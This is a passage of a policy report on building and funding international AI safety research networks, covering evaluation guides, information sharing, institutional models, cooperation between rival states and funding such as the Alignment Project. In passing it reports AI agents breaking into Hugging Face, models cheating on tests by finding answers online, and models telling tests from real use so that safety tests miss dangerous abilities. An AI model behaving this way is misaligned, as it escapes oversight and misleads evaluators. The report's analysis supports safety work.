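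The Network's record supports that reading only in part. Under its new name it has prioritised measuring what models can do, and its first guide leaves out tests of safeguards. But the 2024 pilot, under the old name, covered school maths and reading comprehension, so "measurement" describes much of what the institutes were already doing together. The new name still implies a narrower commitment, because a body for measurement can meet its aims without ever saying whether a model is safe enough to release.

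### What the members agree on

In February 2026, the members published eight areas of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several correspond to problems in the joint tests. The members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check the records of what a model did. Evaluators should also report uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and choose methods that suit whether they want to measure a model's best or everyday performance. Each evaluation should have its own description, with headline findings that a non-specialist can follow.

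These principles are sound but general, and the members listed five harder questions as still open. These are whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a more specific best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is for evaluators who work for neither governments nor AI developers, and covers tests scored by a program or another model. It recommends dividing the questions into separate groups, for example two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final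 score. If the same questions are used for adjustment and scoring, the instructions may fit them so well that the score overstates the model's ability. The guide also recommends that evaluators check a sample of the machine judge's scores against human judgements, keep full logs, and look for cheating, such as models finding the answers online.

The guide does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It mostly refers readers to other publications for agents, and it appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The members say they will work on agents next. A new evaluator can use the guide to produce a reliable score, but will need other help to decide whether the score is a reason for alarm.

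The UK AI Security Institute summarised papers by three institutes on the open questions. Singapore's paper examined how to test whole systems. France's paper advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision their work will inform, run light tests first and go deeper only if these show a signal. Even so, the guide leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. The answer may determine whether an institute with a small budget can take part at all.

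### What institutes should tell one another

The United States and Britain have frontier AI developers within their borders, so their institutes have information that other members cannot easily get. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposed a way to decide how much of it to share. Assuming that sharing would do some good, she sorts the information into three groups according to whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak could speed up AI development or help someone misuse a model.

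| Information | Proposed default | What other members gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Share with all | Common methods and a faster start | Low |
| Detailed test methods, results after a model's release, early research, forecasts | Decide case by case | The means to repeat and build on the work | A leak could show attackers how to bring out a dangerous ability |
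| Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on developers | Withhold from the Network, perhaps share with one trusted ally | Early warning | Companies stop cooperating, or rivals and criminals gain valuable secrets |

(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

One argument for sharing is that it would serve the British and American institutes' own interests. If members agree on standards, their companies face fewer conflicting demands, and developers have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. More institutes could also contribute to the research. But when Thurnherr wrote, both institutes largely depended on companies' goodwill for access to models, and a company might stop giving access if they shared its secrets with ten governments.

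The pilot shows that the middle group is the most difficult. The three teams found the fault in Singapore's maths score only because they exchanged code and complete logs. With the scores alone, they would have known that they disagreed but not why. Sharing logs is harmless for school maths, but institutes could not share the logs of a weapons test so freely. In their published exercises, the members have largely avoided this problem by using public question sets and, in most cases, open models. Their success at sharing is therefore little evidence of how they would handle a dangerous result.

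Canada's institute argued in 2026 for as much transparency as possible, with "selective disclosure" for the exceptions. Evaluators would explain their purpose and method but withhold sensitive questions on weapons or hacking and details of successful jailbreaks. This would protect both the public and the test, but outsiders could not check the findings with the highest stakes. A second institute could partly remedy this by repeating the test in secret and publishing only whether it got the same result.

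Too much sharing risks what Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture". Some duplication is worth funding, because if every institute adopted the same software, questions and scoring rule, they would all make the same mistake and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Under Thurnherr's proposal, countries without frontier developers would usually not see results before a model's release, so they could not use them to prepare for it. She expected the balance to change if institutes gained legal powers to demand information, because they would then depend less on companies' goodwill.

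### From shared methods to shared research

The joint tests are good evidence that government scientists in different countries can work together on methods. The teams shared software, corrected one another's errors and brought in languages that no single institute could have covered well. Kenya's team, for example, wrote ten of the fraud tasks and assessed answers in Kiswahili. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) called the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come from the AI summits.

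A research network would need to do more than the existing network does. The institutes have announced neither a common fund to which universities could apply nor a procedure for new countries to join. Researchers, companies and civil society groups have attended the Network's meetings, but only as guests. Academics can contribute through a national institute that wants their help. Those whose country has no such institute can use the published guide and software, but have no say in what the members test next.

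Wider membership would not be enough by itself. The American consortium that changed its name in 2026 has had about 280 member organisations, including companies and universities, yet FedScoop found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The Network, with only ten members, has published its mistakes in detail. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel so that a wider group of countries can help define what the institutes measure. This would give researchers outside the ten members a way to join the discussion, though they would still need money and access to models to do the work.

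## How could a wider research network be organised?

International science has four precedents for a wider network. Countries can share one central laboratory, link regional centres through a common fund, set up a body that only awards grants, or appoint a panel to review existing research. Two such panels already cover AI. For new research, a grant-making body looks like the easiest place to start, since it can pay people where they already work. A central laboratory would suit experiments that need a lot of compute or tight security, but it would take longer to build, and developers would have to agree to supply it with models.

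The table describes one long-running example of each form.

| Form | Example | Who governs | How members pay | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central laboratory | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva | A council of member states, with one vote each | In proportion to national income | Five years from first proposal (1949) to a treaty in force (1954); first accelerator in 1957 |
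| Federation of centres | CGIAR, a group of agricultural research centres | A council of donors and developing countries; the centres are separate legal bodies | Voluntary gifts to a trust fund, either pooled or earmarked | Two years (1969–1971), using four existing centres |
| Grant-making body | Human Frontier Science Program, for the life sciences | Trustees from member governments; a council of scientists oversees the science | Contributions from each government, with Japan long the largest payer | Two years from Japan's proposal (1987) to an office in Strasbourg (1989); first grants in 1990 |
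| Assessment panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A plenary of all member governments | Voluntary gifts to a trust fund; the authors are unpaid | Founded in 1988; first report in 1990 |

### A central laboratory

CERN's members share accelerators that none of them would build alone. CERN's staff run the accelerators, while most of the physicists who use them work for universities elsewhere and take the data back to them.

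Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. It would have large amounts of compute, its own engineers and access to advanced models under agreements with their developers. Leading researchers would work there on making AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. The group, which included Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff, expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project and others to join later. To attract members, they suggested publishing the safety findings but letting member states jointly own any commercially valuable inventions, or license them cheaply. They did not propose a budget, a formula for contributions or a voting rule, so their plan leaves open most of what CERN's treaty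 settled.

They also raised two serious objections to their own idea. The first is that safety researchers may do better work close to the people who build the models, and moving them to a new laboratory could leave developers with too little safety expertise. Joint appointments might limit that loss. The second is that developers have good reason to refuse researchers close access to a model, since anyone who can study it closely may also be able to copy it or learn how to build a similar one.

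Ho and colleagues thought the project could reduce this risk by dividing up sensitive information and reviewing work internally. They also pointed out that not all research needs the same access. A team can develop evaluations by sending queries to a model over the internet. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough. A laboratory could therefore start with older models and those that anyone can download, although some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest models.

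The phrase "CERN for AI" also covers much larger plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 Euractiv headline saying that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signalled approval of a €100 billion "CERN for AI" proposal. That is more than 50 times Manifund's estimate of all giving to AI safety in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several other proposals, including Miotti and Wasil's *Taking Control*, which would create a single, internationally governed institution for research on advanced AI.

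The cost and independence of such a laboratory would depend on whether it studied other people's models or built its own. If it only studied them, it could start small but would need the developers' cooperation. Building frontier models would give it complete access to them but cost far more. It would also make the laboratory a developer with a stake in the results of its own safety tests, so its research on those models would no longer be independent in the sense used here.

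### Regional centres and grants

CGIAR began with four existing centres, in the Philippines, Mexico, Nigeria and Colombia. Donors support them jointly, but each centre works near the crops and farmers it studies. An AI version might have a centre in Nairobi that tests models in Kiswahili and another in Jakarta that tests them in Indonesian, sharing software and a budget. The Network already works a little like this, but has no common budget. The institute proposed in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) could become one of the centres.

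Donors to CGIAR can pay into a common pool or earmark money for a particular centre or project. The more they earmark, the more the centres follow the donors' separate priorities instead of a joint programme. An AI federation would probably have the same problem.

The Human Frontier Science Program funds joint projects by scientists in different countries and has no laboratories or centres of its own. Teams submit proposals, other scientists review them, and the winning teams receive the money. The team leader has to work in a member country, but the other members can work anywhere. If an AI safety fund had the same rule, a group in Lagos could design a test of how models answer medical questions in Hausa, and a partner in Toronto could run it on a large cluster, but the Lagos group could not lead the project unless Nigeria had joined. The fund would need to drop that rule if developing countries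 were to help choose the research questions.

The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called for international research funds, which is closer to this grant-based approach than to CERN. Grants can pay for salaries and rented compute, but they can't make a company give researchers access to its model. University offices are also poorly suited to storing the results of tests on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

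### Speed, people, secrets and votes

CGIAR and the Human Frontier Science Program each took about two years to set up, and the IPCC published its first report within two years of its founding. CERN needed nearly eight years from the first proposal to its first working machine, with much of that time spent on construction. An AI laboratory could rent compute and start sooner, but it would still have to negotiate membership, a site and contracts with developers. Large joint projects can also fall far behind schedule. ITER is nine years late, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The Network, which needed no treaty, held its first meeting six months after the Seoul agreement. Even if a new body took only two years to set up, the models it was meant to study would be out of date before it opened.

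A laboratory would also compete for scarce researchers. If it hired 200 of the roughly 600 technical staff counted in 2025, it would employ a third of the field. Ho and colleagues hoped its prestige would instead attract scientists who do not yet work on AI safety, which is plausible but untested. Grants and regional centres let people stay where they are. This suits a lecturer in Dhaka who cannot move to Geneva, but she would lack the engineers and daily conversations that make a large laboratory productive.

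CERN is a poor model for handling secrecy. Its treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, whereas an AI safety laboratory would have to keep some findings secret. A single guarded site is still the best of the four forms for such work, because a federation has more places from which a finding could leak and a grant-maker has little control over what happens in the laboratories it funds. One solution is to fund publishable research through grants and leave the dangerous tests to a few government institutes, although outsiders could not check the institutes' results.

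None of the precedents guarantees poorer countries much influence. CERN gives each member an equal vote, but only countries that can afford to join get one. CGIAR reserves seats for developing countries on a council where donors hold the majority. In the IPCC, every government has a say without paying a fixed fee, but governments approve a summary of research that others have chosen and funded.

A country can also have a vote in a network and still depend on whoever supplies its compute and models. The UN panel's first report proposed that coalitions of countries pool their compute, money and talent. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects to a proposed UN fund because, if technology companies contribute the compute and the models, countries gain access to AI but not control of it. The objection applies equally to a laboratory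 that runs on donated chips.

### The two assessment panels

Governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by 29 named countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN commented on the drafts. The published list of countries includes China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda but not the United States, which Bucknall and colleagues counted among the 30 countries behind the interim report of 2024. The list may be incomplete, so the omission does not prove that the United States has withdrawn.

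The nominating governments have less power than governments in the IPCC. The experts they nominate give only technical feedback, the writers have full discretion over the text, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. The writers can therefore finish a report in about a year and include findings that a government dislikes, but no government has formally accepted those findings. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The British government therefore has a practical role that other governments lack.

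The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate, which includes AI's effects on the economy, human rights, culture and children. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to review existing research every year, with shorter briefs in between. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts for the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They serve in a personal capacity, although four work mainly for large American technology companies.

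The General Assembly also left the UN panel to write its own rules for handling conflicts of interest, reviewing drafts and settling disagreements. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must draw up and apply these rules while producing a report each year. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments sets such rules. Each IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, so the UN panel has far less time for review.

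The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The UN (2026) summarised the report as warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The first full report is due in 2027. To avoid overlap with the panel's work, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright.

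Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two bodies should find it easy to coordinate. But they are less independent of each other than they look, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation of a conclusion than agreement between two panels with separate leaders would be.

Neither panel can replace funded research, because both mainly review what others have already found. The IPCC can do this well because it has a large science to draw on. Ho and colleagues note that one of its recent assessments cited 14,000 papers, and warn that a similar body for AI would have no such established discipline to protect it from political pressure. The 2026 safety report shows how thin the evidence still is. It found little systematic data on how often criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail, and reported that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use,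 so a safety test may miss a dangerous ability. A panel can describe that problem, but to solve it someone has to design a better test, get access to the models and run it. A panel also can't correct for unpublished research, and if most of the evidence on a model comes from its developer, even a scrupulous review will depend on what the developer chose to measure.

### Agreeing on what to study

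A network also has to decide which research to do first. The most developed attempt at an international agenda comes from Singapore, whose government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025. Before the meeting, a committee of eight scientists, two of them from Tsinghua University in Beijing, circulated a draft based on the first *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times to keep the points on which most agreed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grouped the resulting priorities into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

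The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, was about the same size, with 13 countries represented. The organisers kept all eight committee members and added six more, three from Chinese organisations, two from Singapore and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had contributors from the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes.

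The main change was a fourth area, societal resilience, meaning how hospitals, banks and other institutions can withstand AI failures and misuse. In 2025 this had been a subsection of the control area. The organisers made it a separate area because reported incidents had grown and prevention alone was not enough. They also gave more weight to open models, which they estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A new companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task.

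The revision shows that scientists from rival countries and companies can update a common agenda within a year, but the agenda is less useful as a guide to spending. The 2026 edition identifies urgent topics in each policy area, from cyberattacks to child safety, without setting out how a funder with $20 million should divide the money between them. The organisers describe no vote, and a text based on broad agreement tends to leave out questions that matter greatly to only a few participants. Only 13 countries were represented, so most developing countries had no part in choosing the topics. The agenda includes the need for safety tests in many languages as one item in a list of problems with benchmarks, though one written in Nairobi might well have given this need more prominence.

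The participants also acknowledged that new findings will achieve little unless companies have stronger reasons to use them, since developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods.

### Can rivals belong to the same network?

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests during the Cold War. In the early 1960s the Americans also shared the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accident on either side would endanger both. Bucknall and colleagues use these cases to argue that cooperation between enemies can be rational, then ask which kinds of AI safety research would be safe to share.

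One paper assesses four areas of research against four risks of cooperation between rivals. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper concludes that rivals could cooperate more easily on two of the areas than on the others.

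| Area | Example | Main concerns | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a country used to train a model | Inspectors could learn how a data centre is protected; a partner could build in a way to cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States and companies may shape the rules to their own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner could use it to build stronger AI, or tamper with it | Harder |
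| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also help improve it; some tests draw on secret information | Harder |

Verification is a good subject for joint research because it mostly confirms a claim that someone has already made. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty allowed countries to fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others would see. Protocols are also suitable because they usually record what all sides already know.

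These judgements rest on reasoning about each area, not measurements of past leaks, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits. The risk of leaks can also vary more within an area than between areas. A joint test of whether models produce false information in Hindi and Mandarin would reveal few secrets, though it counts as an evaluation. Work on verifying AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, which neither the US nor China is likely to share. A network that includes both countries would do better to assess each project separately than to approve or forbid whole fields.

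A CERN for AI safety would depend on a shared computing cluster, which, according to these findings, is one of the harder things for rival countries to cooperate on. Rival countries could more easily pay into a fund for open research on how to measure risk, or agree on a common way to report incidents. Their scientists already work together to some extent. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

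On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed it a year earlier, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders. None of the founders named in these reports belongs to the Network.

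WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The Shanghai government's release, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes the agreement in similar terms and mentions no laboratory, research fund or testing programme. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. On this evidence, WAICO competes with the Network more for members and political influence than for research. That could change if WAICO starts to write its own tests or safety standards.

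A complete split is not inevitable. China, Brazil and Indonesia all nominated experts for the 2026 safety report, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing in Shanghai. In November 2025 a group co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge proposed a global system with the UN at its centre. Their report, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), describes the plan for WAICO as a Chinese contribution to global governance.

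Two networks would duplicate some work, and each might dismiss the other's findings as propaganda. One advantage over a single network would be independent confirmation. If a Chinese and a British institute tested the same model separately and both found that it could plan a cyberattack, few governments could dismiss the result as the work of one side. To compare their results, the institutes would need to agree beforehand on what to measure and how to report it. Such protocols are among the safer things for rivals to write together, if they leave out the sensitive details of the attack.

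## How could a global network be paid for?

Governments have so far funded shared AI safety research through voluntary contributions. The clearest example is the Alignment Project, a British-led fund that awarded about £27 million to research teams in eight countries and then closed, with no second round likely in 2026. The UN has proposed a fund about eighty times as large, but it would pay for general AI capacity in developing countries, and no donor appears to have pledged money to it. A small levy on the largest technology companies could raise more each year than the main private donors gave to AI safety in 2025, but a government with those companies on its territory would have to agree to it.

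### Why each country waits for the others

In the earlier example, a $10 million project shared among 50 countries was either funded in full or not at all. The same problem arises when countries can choose how much to pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every dollar of research returns $0.30 to each of ten countries. The group gains $3 per dollar, but a country that pays $10 million gets back only $3 million from its own payment. The table shows its net result, depending on how many of the others also pay $10 million.

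| Other countries paying | If it pays | If it does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | –$7M | $0 |
| Three | +$2M | +$9M |
| All nine | +$20M | +$27M |

In every row, the country is $7 million better off keeping its money. If all ten reason this way, each ends up with nothing when it could have had $20 million.

An agreement that takes effect only when all ten countries pay can change the choice, because a country that refuses gives up a gain of $20 million. A smaller group can also work. Four paying countries gain $2 million each, but three would lose $1 million each, so if one of the four left, the others would have good reason to stop paying. None of the four therefore gains by leaving. A fifth country has little reason to join, because it already gains $12 million as an outsider and would gain only $5 million as a member. With four paying, the net benefit to all ten countries is $80 million,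 out of a possible $200 million. A few rich countries might therefore start a fund fairly easily and then struggle to widen it.

In practice, donors also get things that outsiders do not, such as grants for their own scientists. Canada's institute joined the Alignment Project with a contribution of up to $1 million, which CIFAR, the research organisation that handles the money, said was specifically for Canadian research. Conditions like this make governments more willing to pay, but they leave less for researchers in countries that cannot pay.

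### Five sources of income

| Source | Who pays | Who decides | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Member governments, by a fixed formula | A council of members, which can leave the choice of projects to scientists | High, as long as large members stay and pay on time |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Governments, foundations and companies | A joint panel, sometimes with a say for each donor | Low, unless donors commit for several years |
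| Levy on developers | Companies, by law | The body named in the law | Fairly high, but income follows the industry's spending |
| Required share of research budgets | Developers or public research funders | The company or funder, unless the law sends the money elsewhere | Moderate, as it follows research budgets |
| Endowment | One or more large donors, once | Trustees | High, if the trustees spread the investments |

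A safety network could set each member's contribution by national income, as CERN does. If its yearly budget were $100 million, a country with 20% of the members' combined income would pay $20 million. A country with 0.1% would pay $100,000 and could have an equal vote. No member could wait for the others to pay, although countries outside the network could still read its published work for free. The main objection is that a large payer may pay late or leave. The United States, for example, is charged 22% of the UN's regular budget, and the UN has had to hold back spending when large payments came late. If the network capped each country's share at 20% and kept a quarter of its annual budget in reserve, it could survive for a year without its largest payer. After that, it would have to find new money or shrink.

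A voluntary pooled fund needs no treaty and can start within months, but a donor can drop out whenever its budget or minister changes. Long, binding pledges would reduce this risk. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how the vaccine alliance Gavi used them. Donor countries made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turned the pledges into bonds, which investors bought, so Gavi received the cash at once. The donors' later payments went to the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years.

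If ten countries each promised a safety network $10 million a year for 15 years, bonds backed by those pledges at 4% interest would raise about $1.1 billion immediately. The pledges would total $1.5 billion, and the difference would go on interest. The interest could be worth paying to build a laboratory or a computing cluster, which has to exist before anyone can use it. Borrowing makes less sense for salaries, which the network could pay from the pledges as they arrived.

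A levy on big technology companies could bring in far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans, so that figure is probably a little low. A 0.1% levy on this spending would raise about $725 million a year, which is more than the $570 million in Manifund's table of AI safety funders for 2025 and about twenty times the first round of the Alignment Project.

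Capital spending is an imperfect base for such a levy. It includes data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, and it misses developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic where they rent their computing power, so they would pay only indirectly, through higher prices. Companies would also object that the levy puts them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals that don't pay it. A government could charge the levy on sales within its borders so that foreign companies paid too, and at 0.1% the cost is probably too small to justify moving a data centre. The harder problem is political, because all four companies are American and a levy on their total spending would need approval from the US Congress. Other governments could charge the levy only on business done in their own countries, which would raise less.

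Income from a levy would also rise as the AI industry grew, giving the network a financial interest in the growth whose risks it studies. A law could reduce that interest by setting the payment at a fixed dollar amount for five years at a time.

Governments could instead require a share of research budgets to go to safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. A company could meet such a requirement by relabelling ordinary product work as safety, and it would still control what it published. The law could require companies to send part of the money to an outside fund, but that would amount to a levy. A required share suits public funders better. If a national research council with an annual AI budget of $500 million reserved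 5% for safety, it would award $25 million a year through its existing review panels, without a treaty. Other AI researchers would lose that money and would probably resist.

An endowment would free a network from yearly fundraising, but at a 4% annual return it would need $2.5 billion to spend $100 million a year forever. This could lock money away during the years when it might matter most. If the trustees instead planned to spend everything over ten years, $1 billion would pay for about $123 million of research a year at the same return. The new fortunes built on AI are large enough to provide this, but the donors would need to give cash or let the trustees sell the shares. Otherwise the network's budget would depend on the share price of a company whose models it tests.

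### The Venice proposal

The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 wanted far more money than any existing fund provides. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, names Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang as the conveners. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for "a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds", which should grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures". It gives no percentage, deadline or formula for dividing the cost.

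Even 1%, a low reading of "significant", would be ambitious. If the world spends $200 billion a year on developing AI, the cautious figure used earlier for investment in capabilities, 1% is $2 billion, slightly more than the $1.85 billion that Manifund's table suggests for all AI safety funders in 2026. Ten per cent is $20 billion. That would employ 40,000 people at an assumed $500,000 per researcher, including compute, whereas the 2025 count found about 600 in technical safety work. The funds would have to train most of their grantees, so the only plausible reading is that funding would increase gradually.

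The funds would also pay for work on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues judged to be one of the easier areas for rivals such as China and the United States to cooperate in. If a developer tells a government that its new model failed every test of bioweapons knowledge, officials who can't inspect the model have to take the company's word for it. The Venice group wanted methods that would let officials confirm the test results, and that the promised safeguards were in place, without exposing private data. Later, states might use similar methods to check one another's declarations of large training runs, through independent audits, software logs or features built into AI chips.

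The statement is less clear about company money. It lists corporations among those who should enable research through the funds. But where it explains how to keep the research independent, it calls for a wide range of "governments and philanthropists" and leaves corporations out. Both passages would be consistent with companies contributing a minority of the money and having no vote on how to spend it, but the statement does not propose this.

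No fund of this name appears to have followed. The Alignment Project opened less than eleven months later with a similar mix of donors, and Bengio sits on its advisory board. But it is much smaller and has a different focus. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists the project's two main questions as how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

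### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and its funding reached £27 million in February 2026. The table, based on the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, shows who joined at each stage.

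| Donors | From the launch | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | The British and Canadian institutes, UK Research and Innovation, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Australia's institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Foundations, research organisations and investors | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

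OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. According to Business Today, the company said its grant did not influence how the fund selects projects.

Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. The 60 projects share about £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for experiments larger than most universities can afford. Non-profits and universities usually receive grants, while companies may receive an investment in exchange for shares.

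According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, researchers anywhere in the world could apply, whether from a university, non-profit, start-up or independent team. Applicants first sent an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Each shortlisted team then worked for about four weeks with a "research sponsor", a specialist from the institute who helped to improve the proposal. A separate panel assessed the final version to avoid favouritism.

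The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of all applications. About 60% of the shortlisted teams received funding, which suggests that most of the selection was based on the short outlines. Under the original timetable, reviewers had only a week to assess the outlines.

The 60 projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applicants from at least 34 other countries therefore received nothing. The government did not name the eight, but the three projects that the institute described in detail are all North American. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives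 would keep AI systems under control. A team at Stanford is trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

Without a breakdown of applications by country, it is impossible to tell whether the reviewers were biased or received more strong proposals from a few places. But several of the fund's rules make it hard for new research groups to compete. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists training among the costs that a grant cannot cover, because teams should already have the skills they need. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress, so a university has to pay the first salaries itself, although the institute may make one advance payment in exceptional cases. The institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for others.

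These rules are reasonable for a funder who wants results quickly and has to account for public money, but they could exclude a new group in Dhaka. Such a group might need a year to train two researchers and have no cash to pay them in the meantime. If a global network accepted applicants from any country, as the Alignment Project does, it would also need to offer advance payments and separate training grants. Otherwise, most of its money would probably go to countries that already have strong laboratories.

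The Alignment Project is in effect a group of donors who share an application form and a review process but keep some control over their own money. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each donor may score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. The institute expected any limits on publication to vary with the donor and the type of project. This arrangement probably made it easier to recruit sixteen backers, but it also means that two teams doing similar work could have different rights to publish it. A common publication rule would fix this, at the risk of losing the donors who wanted a say.

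The British government promised in February 2026 that a second round of *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's grant programme, would open that summer. By August *The Alignment Project* had closed applications and described a similar programme as "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes. Researchers who had spent months preparing for the second round had to look elsewhere. The programme's sixteen backers did not guarantee a second round, so having many donors does not remove the need for commitments that cover several years.

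### The UN's proposed fund

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN recommended a Global Fund for AI to give every country a minimum ability to use and adapt the technology. Governments then asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to pay for it. His July 2025 report, A/79/966, sets out several options but does not assess how well they would suit safety research. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement based on how such research works.

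| Option | How it would work | Fit with safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction contributions | Large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions | Good, if the companies have no say over projects |
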